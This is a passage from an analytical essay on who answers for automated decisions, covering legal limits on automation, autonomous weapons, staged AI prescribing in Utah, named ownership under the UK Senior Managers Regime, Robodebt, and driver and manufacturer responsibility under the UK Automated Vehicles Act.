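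Letting software grant claims but not refuse them provides some of the benefits of automation, because eligible people get their money sooner and officers have more time for doubtful files. But nobody sees the wrong approvals, and an officer who receives only the files that the software didn't approve may start to treat each referral as a recommendation to refuse.

### How legal rules draw the line

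Germany generally limits full automation to decisions that involve no discretion. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision allows it and there is "weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum" (neither discretion nor a margin of judgement), as quoted in LexMea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. Legislators, rather than agencies, therefore choose what to automate, and so far they have chosen little. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registration as the few practical examples. They consider it a borderline case when an agency's internal rules already dictate how officials use their discretion. If such rules are enough to meet the condition, an agency could remove discretion by writing them and then automate the decisions.

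Other German laws are looser. Tax offices may assess people automatically unless an official has reason to look at the case, and taxpayers can supply that reason by filling in a special section of the return. Bavaria dropped the discretion test in 2022, but it requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to offer advice and hearings with a person.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal systems into four impact levels, partly by how reversible their effects are. In the 2023 version, systems at Levels I and II could decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the "final decision must be made by a human." The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A draft of the amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the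 Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the sentence requiring a human final decision and added that people review the system's output "for accuracy and appropriateness".

Departments find a system's level with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points, and a person must take the final decision from Level III, which begins at 51%. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with 98 risk points, or 58%, would then fall to about 49%, and a person would no longer have to take the final decision. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so knowing less about a system can lower its level.

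Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that contain suitable safeguards.

The UK inherited this rule but has largely reversed it. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

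ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK data protection regulator, describes two remaining restrictions. An organisation needs special grounds, such as explicit consent, to automate a significant decision that uses sensitive data like health records. It also can't rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a list of pre-approved purposes for which organisations don't have to weigh the effect on people's rights. Otherwise it may automate the decision if it tells people about it and lets them respond, ask for a person to intervene and contest the result. UK law would now generally allow the benefits agency to remove its officer altogether if it used no sensitive data. In an EU country, the agency would probably need a law that authorised the system.

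Some American states have reserved particular professional decisions for people. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from acting to "deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that determination. Software may still approve care. In 2026, Arizona followed by requiring a medical director to review such denials individually and exercise independent judgement. Arizona's wording rules out the batch signing reported at Cigna more directly than California's does.

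Illinois has reserved the whole relationship between therapist and client for people. Since August 2025, it has prohibited AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for paperwork and, with safeguards, for support. The law is easiest to defend by appeal to existing duty, since a therapist owes a client care that software can't owe. It does less for people without a therapist, who may confide in a general-purpose chatbot that isn't marketed as therapy and may fall outside the ban.

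### Autonomous weapons

The most heated argument over which decisions to reserve for people is about weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. No treaty specifically on such weapons is in force. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, so a single state can block agreement. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft the elements of an "instrument", binding or not, in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026.

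More than 100 states, including Austria, Mexico and Costa Rica, want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2023, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the UN Secretary-General called for states to conclude one by 2026. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. It would restrict when and where armies may use the rest, and against which targets. Supporters of a ban often appeal to the moral weight of the decision to kill, because an autonomous weapon could kill someone whom no person decided to kill.

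The United States, Russia, India and Israel have opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons, mainly arguing that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons or that a treaty would be premature. The United States has also made the accuracy argument, that autonomy can make attacks more precise and spare civilians. China has backed a ban on a narrowly defined group of weapons, including those that nobody can stop once they are launched. In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution on autonomous weapons, with the United States and Russia among the opponents.

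Much depends on when a person has to decide. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could arguably do that by approving a mission hours before the weapon picks a target. The commander would answer for running a foreseeable kind of risk, as Lauwaert and Oimann argue, but could not explain why the weapon struck a particular person. Many supporters of a treaty on such weapons want "control" as well as judgment, a word that suggests someone must be able to limit or stop the attack.

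### Utah's staged handover

A decision reserved for people can later be automated. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), reports that the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments and that physician oversight loosens in stages. Acne is a sensible place to try this because most mistakes should be minor and easy to correct.

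A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and can answer for each one, given enough time and enough information about the patient. This stage also tests the system, though only on a small sample. If the physician finds no serious errors among the 100 patients, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 3% (the usual 95% confidence limit).

Up to the 500th patient, the physician reviews decisions after the system has made them. The physician can now stop a treatment but can't prevent the patient from starting it. This is probably good enough for a cream that irritates the skin, but it would be a poor arrangement for a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. The physician is responsible for reviewing decisions promptly and carefully. The company has to answer for harm that occurs before the review, since it built the system and could have prevented the error.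 If no errors are found across all 500 patients, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 0.6%.

After that the physician checks a weekly sample, and most patients get a prescription that no person has looked at. Suppose the system treats 400 people a week, the physician checks 20 of them, and a new fault affects one patient in 100. Each sample has about an 18% chance of including an affected patient. The fault would more likely than not go unnoticed for three weeks and affect about a dozen people in that time. The physician can't fairly answer for prescriptions outside the sample, so someone at the company has to, and that person needs the power to shut the system off. The state officials who approved the stages should answer for deciding that a sample was enough.

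The ICO guidance doesn't apply in Utah, but by its standard both later stages would count as solely automated. It requires a person to be involved in every decision before it takes effect, and it rejects occasional spot checks because they miss some decisions. The stages Becker's describes depend on the number of patients. It would be safer if they also depended on results, so that the physician went back to approving every prescription if the errors in a sample exceeded a set limit.

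### A human in name

Rules that apply only to fully automated decisions give organisations a reason to add a person to the process. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses statistics to predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. If so, Article 22 of the GDPR would cover neither of them, because the score was not a decision and the bank's decision was not fully automated.

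The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. This places duties on SCHUFA, which knows how it calculates the score, while the bank's staff may not. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one commentator's criticism that the ruling may weaken legal protection, because it is fairly easy to establish whether a person took part in a decision but much harder to prove how far a score influenced them. The criticism is partly fair, but the easier test mostly helped organisations that could show a person had signed off on the decision.

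A legal challenge to a decision can depend on whether the official record shows that a person made it. In the Canadian case Haghshenas v Canada, an applicant argued that officials had refused his work permit with the help of AI in Chinook, software that displays immigration files. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the judge rejected this argument because the evidence showed that a visa officer had made the decision. The immigration department says that Chinook neither uses AI to make decisions nor recommends them, and it may well be right. Still, an applicant can't tell from the fact that an officer decided how closely the officer read the file.

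New York City's hiring-tool law, Local Law 144, leaves employers to judge for themselves whether a person makes the decision. Under the law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers who use a covered tool must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the previous year, publish a summary and notify candidates. But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that the law doesn't apply.

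In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These figures don't give a rate of lawbreaking, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no audit is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool isn't covered. Official enforcement did not establish the rate either. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors who examined the same companies found at least 17 potential problems.

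What a signature changes therefore depends heavily on how the rule defines its scope:

| Rule | When it applies | What a person's signature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | The authority issues the decision entirely by automatic means | The decision may fall outside the section, even if the person adds little |
| Canada's directive | Software makes or supports the decision | Nothing about whether the directive applies |
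| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is solely automated | Less since SCHUFA, if the person draws strongly on a score |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | No person is meaningfully involved | Nothing, unless the person's involvement is meaningful |
| California's insurance law | An insurer denies, delays or changes care as medically unnecessary | It can satisfy the law if a competent professional made the determination |
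| New York City's hiring law | The tool's output dominates the decision | The employer may fall outside the law if its recruiters weigh other factors as heavily |

Canada's scope rule is the hardest to evade. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive still applies when an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the impact assessment by adding a reviewer. However, at the higher impact levels, where the directive requires a human decision, a department could still meet that requirement with a decision that is human in name only.

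We have some evidence about whether organisations follow such rules, but very little about whether the rules keep anyone answerable. The ICO (2026) reports "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement" in the draft impact assessment for its new guidance. Fully automated decisions have remained rare in Germany, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think this is partly because of its restrictive law. But German law does little to restrict software that only advises officials, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may stop using their discretion and just accept the software's recommendations.

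No study appears to have compared what affected people could find out, and from whom, before and after one of these limits took effect. California would be a good place to compare refusals of care from before and after January 2025. Researchers could ask how long doctors spent on each file, how often they disagreed with the software, and whether they could explain the refusal to the patient.

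## Naming the people who answer inside an organisation

When a rule reserves a decision for people, the organisation still has to settle which people. Each choice on the benefits agency's map that could lead to somebody losing their home needs an owner, meaning the holder of a named post who answers for the choice even if other people do the work.

### What an owner needs

Suppose the agency makes its head of housing support responsible for the refusal threshold. A written statement should say that she decides whether the model may recommend refusals and at what score, and that she answers for any wrongful refusals that result. It should also say that the head of data, not she, is responsible for the wage data. A statement that made her responsible for "the ethical use of AI" would be useless, because nobody could tell whether she had failed.

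She also needs the authority to suspend the model the same day, without asking anyone whose savings target depends on it. That authority is of little use without a budget. If ten officers clear 400 claims a day with the model's help and could clear only 100 without it, switching it off means finding thirty more officers or letting the queue grow by 300 claims a day. An owner who can't do either will probably leave the model running.

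People change jobs more often than agencies replace software, so ownership of a system should be attached to a post, with a record of who held the post and when. The outgoing holder should list known faults, unresolved complaints and unanswered legal questions, and the successor should sign the list. Otherwise both have a truthful excuse when a problem comes up later, the successor because they didn't know about it and the predecessor because they had already left the post.

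The agency also needs a rule for problems that involve two owners, such as the mistaken-identity refusal. The head of data may have thought the matching was good enough for statistics, while the head of housing assumed it was good enough for refusals. A workable rule is that either of them can stop the model, both must agree to restart it, and a named superior settles any dispute within a week. Stopping the model can also do harm, so the agency has to decide in advance what happens to claims while it is stopped. Here it would be sensible to keep paying existing claimants.

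### One owner, several owners or a committee

A single senior owner is easiest for outsiders to deal with, because the claimant or a regulator knows whom to ask. It also means that one person has to weigh savings against wrongful refusals, instead of each being left to a different department. But senior owners are usually not involved in the details, and a person who owns forty systems may not understand any of them.

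Dividing ownership puts each choice closer to the people who understand it. An engineering manager, for example, can answer for record matching far better than a chief executive. The weakness is that where two owners' work meets, each may do a competent job while relying on an assumption about the other's work that nobody has checked.

Committees are good at finding objections but much worse at answering for the result. A lawyer, a caseworker and a statistician will notice different problems, and some knowledge remains when one member leaves. But Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped accountability for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making".

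For most systems that affect people's lives, it seems best to make one senior person responsible for the decision to launch, continue or withdraw the system, and to make specialists responsible for its parts. A committee can advise and record its dissents, but the senior person should have to sign a reply to any dissent she overrules. This takes time, and a small charity using software to sort its emails would not need such an arrangement.

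### The Senior Managers Regime

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is the fullest working example of named ownership. It grew out of the 2013 commission, which wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". It has covered banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, runs it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

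The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the regime works. A regulator must approve anyone taking one of the most senior posts, such as chief executive, head of finance or chair of the risk committee. Each senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities* setting out their duties, and each firm keeps a map showing how the posts fit together. Firms must also allocate prescribed responsibilities, including one for outsourcing, among their senior managers. Below this level, firms themselves certify every year that staff who could do significant damage are fit for their jobs.

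Senior managers have to take reasonable steps to control the business they are responsible for, and to delegate with care. When something goes wrong, a manager is culpable only if the regulator shows that they did less than could reasonably be expected of someone in that post.

In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new platform, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB managed its main supplier properly, and had not done enough to test the supplier's assurances that it was ready. The regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million. A manager who accepts a software company's accuracy figures without checking them on the firm's own customers would be taking a similar risk.

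### Whether managers behave differently

In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had brought meaningful changes for the better in behaviour. But the PRA was asking firms it regulates whether its own rules worked, and it advised some caution about the answers. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, adds that the roughly 120 firms surveyed were less than a tenth of the 1,500 the PRA regulates.

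In an independent survey, the Banking Standards Board asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because staff were judging their bosses rather than themselves. But the survey still measured opinions, the mix of employees changed as more firms took part, and there was no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

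Records of what firms did are less encouraging. A firm must notify the regulator when it disciplines someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, a number it called modest. There were roughly 7,850 senior posts at the time, though some people held more than one. The low count could mean that senior managers rarely broke the rules, that firms rarely disciplined those who did, or that firms failed to report it.

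Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents that led them to cut a responsible person's bonus or other variable pay. However, the rules allowing these cuts existed before the regime, and the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added anything.

The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and its 2020 report, when 16 were still open. The cases it had concluded by then mainly concerned breaches of earlier standards. It never formally rejected a candidate for a senior post, but firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020, some perhaps because they expected a refusal.

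The PRA's supervisors may have changed their behaviour more than anyone else. In their letters, they increasingly asked firms to name the senior manager who would deal with a particular risk, and about 70% of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. The evidence suggests that the regime makes it easier to find the right person to question, but there is much weaker evidence that this person then runs the business more carefully.

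### Applying the regime to AI

The regime has no senior post for AI. The chief operations function covers a firm's internal technology, so its holder is an obvious candidate to answer for a lending model. But the head of lending may have chosen to use the model, and the chief risk officer may have approved its error rate, so the firm has to specify in its statements what each of them answers for.

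In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for clearer rules in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the committee concluded that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on accountability for harm caused through AI, including the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. This guidance is central to the reasonable-steps duty, because a manager who cannot inspect a model's reasoning needs to know what else will count as a check.

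The regulators replied in April. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA pointed to a 2024 update that explained how the Senior Managers Regime applies to AI. The Mills Review, a separate review for the FCA, then considered the future of AI in retail finance and left the regime unchanged, although A&O Shearman expected clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*).

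The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice. Governance and accountability is one of the guidance's three main subjects, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the guidance did little to clarify what regulators expect, as Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports.

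In late November the FCA added a page setting out its expectations for AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) summarises it as a reminder that obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. They therefore cannot blame the agent, but the reminder does not specify how much testing is enough. Firms may learn this from enforcement. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect action after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 financial companies.

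### Robodebt

Named people were in charge of Australia's Robodebt scheme, including a minister and the permanent head of a department, but it still demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who did not owe it. The scheme used simple arithmetic and no machine learning.

People on Australian benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office usually knows only what an employer paid them over a longer period, often the whole year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what each person had reported. If the figures differed and the person could not explain the difference, which often meant finding payslips from years before, the system could treat the average as their real income and calculate a debt.

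A woman might have no work for thirteen fortnights and correctly report earning nothing, then find a job and earn A$26,000 in the other thirteen. Averaged over the year, her wages come to A$1,000 a fortnight. It would therefore look as if she had hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits, and the system would bill her for payments she was fully entitled to. Officials had used averaging before, but staff had also checked cases and contacted employers. The new scheme removed most of those checks and moved the burden of proof to the person receiving the letter.

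The Department of Human Services ran the payments and proposed the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law behind it. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with that law. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, approved further work on the proposal after a briefing that indicated new legislation was needed. The version that went to Cabinet soon afterwards stated that no new legislation was needed and did not make clear that the scheme would rely on averaging. Cabinet approved it as a savings measure.

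Warnings continued after the launch. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not take these rulings to a court by appealing, and it kept using the method for everyone else. In 2018 an outside law firm gave Social Services draft advice that the practice was unlawful, but the department never had the draft finalised. The government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, also concluded that such debts were unlawful. Later that month it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

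By then, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a class-action settlement. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Two mothers gave evidence to the later inquiry about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

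The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled when he failed to ask why the proposal no longer said legislation was needed. Morrison rejected this, saying ministers were entitled to rely on their department's advice. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading but stayed silent, aware that the minister wanted the scheme and that the savings depended on averaging. In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred individuals to other bodies for possible further action.

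The Australian Public Service Commission finished its own inquiry in September 2024. It found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It attributed 12 of these breaches to Campbell and 13 to Renée Leon, who took over Human Services in 2017 and was in charge when averaging stopped. The penalties included reprimands, fines and demotions, but the inquiry could not penalise anyone who had already left the public service.

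In June 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it. Its inspector then found that the head of the commission had mishandled a conflict of interest in that decision. After an independent reconsideration, the commission announced in February 2025 that it would investigate all six, ten years after Morrison approved the proposal.

The Royal Commission found that Campbell had the duty, knowledge and power to speak up but did not, so better job descriptions would not have been enough. Several of the arrangements described above would have made it harder to stay silent. The departments needed a rule for overlapping responsibilities that stopped Human Services from launching the scheme until a named lawyer at Social Services had signed that the method was lawful. Leon should have received a handover record listing the unresolved legal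 question. The tribunal rulings should have gone to someone with the authority to suspend the scheme and no savings target to meet.

### The named person as scapegoat

Naming an owner may just give an organisation somebody to blame. A company could appoint a head of responsible AI with a staff of two and no power over product launches, then dismiss her after the first scandal. She would be a more senior example of Elish's moral crumple zone. The triage experiments described earlier add to this worry, because participants hardly excused the nurse when the design was bad.

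An owner with a proper statement is harder to scapegoat than an employee without one. The statement, written before anything went wrong, records what she could and could not control. The reasonable-steps test then applies to what she did with that control. If she asked for money to test the model on real claims and the finance director refused in writing, much of the responsibility moves to the finance director. Organisations should therefore let people decline ownership of a system they cannot stop, and should keep a record of what owners asked for and what they received.

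The record protects the owner only if someone outside her chain of command reads it. A board that wants a culprit can ignore it, and a regulator that rarely investigates senior people will not correct the board. Ownership can also lead managers to avoid useful tools or collect signatures to protect themselves. The PRA reported that initial nervousness about its regime had faded as managers got used to it, though the small number of enforcement cases may also have reassured them.

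### The organisation as the one that answers

Another view is that the search for individuals is partly misguided, because the organisation itself can be responsible. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can fairly be blamed if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgements about that choice and has enough control to act on them. Its judgements may also differ from those of its members.

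A version of their main example works for the benefits agency. A panel of three agrees to launch a model only if it is accurate enough *and* officers have time to check it:

| Panel member | Accurate enough? | Time to check? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on the two questions and follows its rule, it launches the model, although two of its three members oppose the launch. When the claimant loses his flat, B and C can each say that they opposed the launch, and A can say that the panel as a whole answered both questions. List and Pettit argue that blaming only individuals in such cases can leave a shortfall in responsibility. Doing so would also encourage people to organise themselves so that nobody in particular was responsible for harmful decisions.

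In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List tentatively argues that if a company can be responsible, a suitably built AI system might be too, because companies and some AI systems are both non-human, goal-directed agents. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they could function as moral agents or if some arrangement transferred liability for what they do. Transferring liability is much easier for an organisation today, because there is no agreed test for whether a system can function as a moral agent.

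Corporate responsibility also has practical advantages. An organisation still exists after its managers retire, and it can pay compensation that no manager could afford. The Australian government refunded A$751 million to Robodebt claimants, which Campbell could not have paid herself.

But taxpayers, including some of the people Robodebt had pursued, paid for the settlements, and a company's fines fall largely on its shareholders. An organisation also needs a person to explain its decisions, and that person may know nothing about what happened. Corporate responsibility should therefore supplement named ownership rather than replace it. List and Pettit do not propose it as a replacement, since they hold that people who act for a group can still be responsible for their own part. The PRA similarly treats individual accountability and the board's collective responsibility as complementary.

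The panel's members share responsibility for agreeing to a voting procedure that could launch a model most of them opposed. The agency could avoid the problem by having the panel advise and the head of housing support decide. She would see that two of the three members were against the launch, and if she went ahead anyway, she would have to explain why. The claimant could then seek compensation from the agency and ask her for her reasons.

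## Dividing responsibility between maker, deployer and operator

The head of housing support can explain why the agency launched the model and where it set the refusal threshold, but probably not how the model matches records, because the provider wrote that part. The provider may reply that its contract required the agency to check every output. When several organisations share a decision, each has a reason to hold another responsible, and blame tends to fall on the officer, who signed the refusal but had no say in the contract.

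### Why blame settles on the operator

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, points out that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. She traces this partly to engineers automating the routine work and leaving the operator to handle whatever the automation can't. The operator therefore gets little practice and has to step in at the worst moment. The rules often still treat the operator as fully in charge. In the United States, the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls.

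Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, but had kept the reactor running. Early headlines still blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

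In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped, so whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor but had not yet reached this plane. Under the certification standards Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so by that definition only the pilots could have failed.

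Elish accepts that these operators made mistakes. The pilots had enough information to recover, and a maintenance worker at Three Mile Island had left a valve shut. She objects that attention to their mistakes hid the people who had shaped their choices. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display wrongly indicated to technicians that it had not delivered a dose. The press blamed the computer, perhaps because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the software fault. These three selected cases suggest that it matters who can produce evidence in the first few days, but they can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

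### Experiments with shared driving

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether ordinary people shift blame in this way. In five studies, participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who was supposed to correct mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine. Participants then rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on 100-point scales.

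In some stories only the secondary driver made a mistake, by steering a safe car into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on that driver, and whether it was a person or a machine made little difference. In others both drivers erred, because the primary driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in. In those cases the 786 participants in the first study rated the person 16.9 points higher than the machine.

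The gap came mainly from leniency towards the machine. A machine in the primary role scored 68 when its backup was another machine, but only 57 when its backup was a person, although the two cars did the same thing. A company that adds a human reviewer may therefore reduce the blame it attracts without making its system safer.

The size of the effect is much less certain. When the researchers presented the stories as newspaper articles, the gap was 10.7 points among 375 participants but only 2.6 points in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Both studies used the same format, so the difference probably comes from who took part. Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers, but a gap of 2.6 points is weak support for that, and jurors hear far more evidence than the participants did.

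### The Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* tries to settle who is responsible before crashes happen. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A system that needs a person to watch the road can't qualify as self-driving, and the person using it remains the driver. The Act therefore has no category in which a person is responsible for monitoring a car that drives itself.

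Every authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. A public register lists the entity. It must be competent and financially sound, and it has general responsibility for keeping the car able to drive itself safely and legally in the places and conditions the government has approved. If the car does something that would be an offence with a person driving, that counts as a "traffic infraction", and nobody has to prove intent. The government can then fine the entity or order it to fix the problem or compensate other road users.

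Suppose a woman switches on an authorised self-driving feature on the motorway and stops driving. While she sits where she could take control, she is the *user-in-charge*. If the car speeds through roadworks, she commits no offence, because she is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. The immunity can continue after she takes over. If the car has already put her in a dangerous position, she is liable only if her driving falls below that of a careful and competent driver.

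The car may issue a *transition demand* for her to take over, which anyone who might legally sit in that seat, including a disabled person, must be able to perceive. The demand starts a transition period long enough for her to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally during this period and alert her again at the end. If she does not take over, the car must deal with that safely. Her immunity ends with the transition period, even if she has not taken control, but she keeps it for an offence that results from the car's failure to deal safely with her not taking over. The Act leaves the length of the period to later regulations, and that length will largely determine whether the handover is fair.

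She remains the driver for other legal purposes, so she must be licensed and sober. She is responsible for unpaid tolls, and for where the car is parked if she leaves it there. She also loses her immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't, and she commits a separate offence if she switches the self-driving feature on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state. She can know about and control all of these things, so her responsibilities are reasonably coherent.

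Some authorised cars will have no user-in-charge. The people inside are only passengers, and a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The government can't penalise the self-driving entity for an infraction caused wholly by the operator's breach of its duties, but it can if the breach was only part of the cause.

The Act also makes it an offence for either company to give the government false safety information or withhold required information. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, rising to 14 if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of the kind of incident that later kills or seriously injures someone. Regulations can require a company to nominate a consenting individual to be responsible for this information. If the company commits the offence, that person does too, unless they took all reasonable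 precautions. Named ownership can therefore be backed by criminal law as well as by a firm's own rules. Separate government inspectors will investigate crashes to find causes, without assigning blame.

### How far the Act is in force

Very little of this division applies yet. The provisions on self-driving entities, users-in-charge and operators had not come into force by June 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), permits for automated passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026. From January 2027, companies may not market a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it as such. The government can't authorise cars under the Act until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and consultation on a draft ran until September. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027,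 according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*.

London's first robotaxi service, run by Uber and the British company Wayve, has kept the older arrangement since it began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026. The cars have private hire licences, so a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel and stay legally responsible throughout the journey, even while software is driving (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). No operator in London had completed the first stage of the new permit process. The government grants the permits, but Transport for London must consent. It is unclear what the city will require, because Transport for London has given no date for publishing its guidance (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026, *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*).

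### Tempe, 2018

An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its 2019 final report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Its engineers had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while their software drove, and had added a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid false alarms.

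Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was looking at her phone. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

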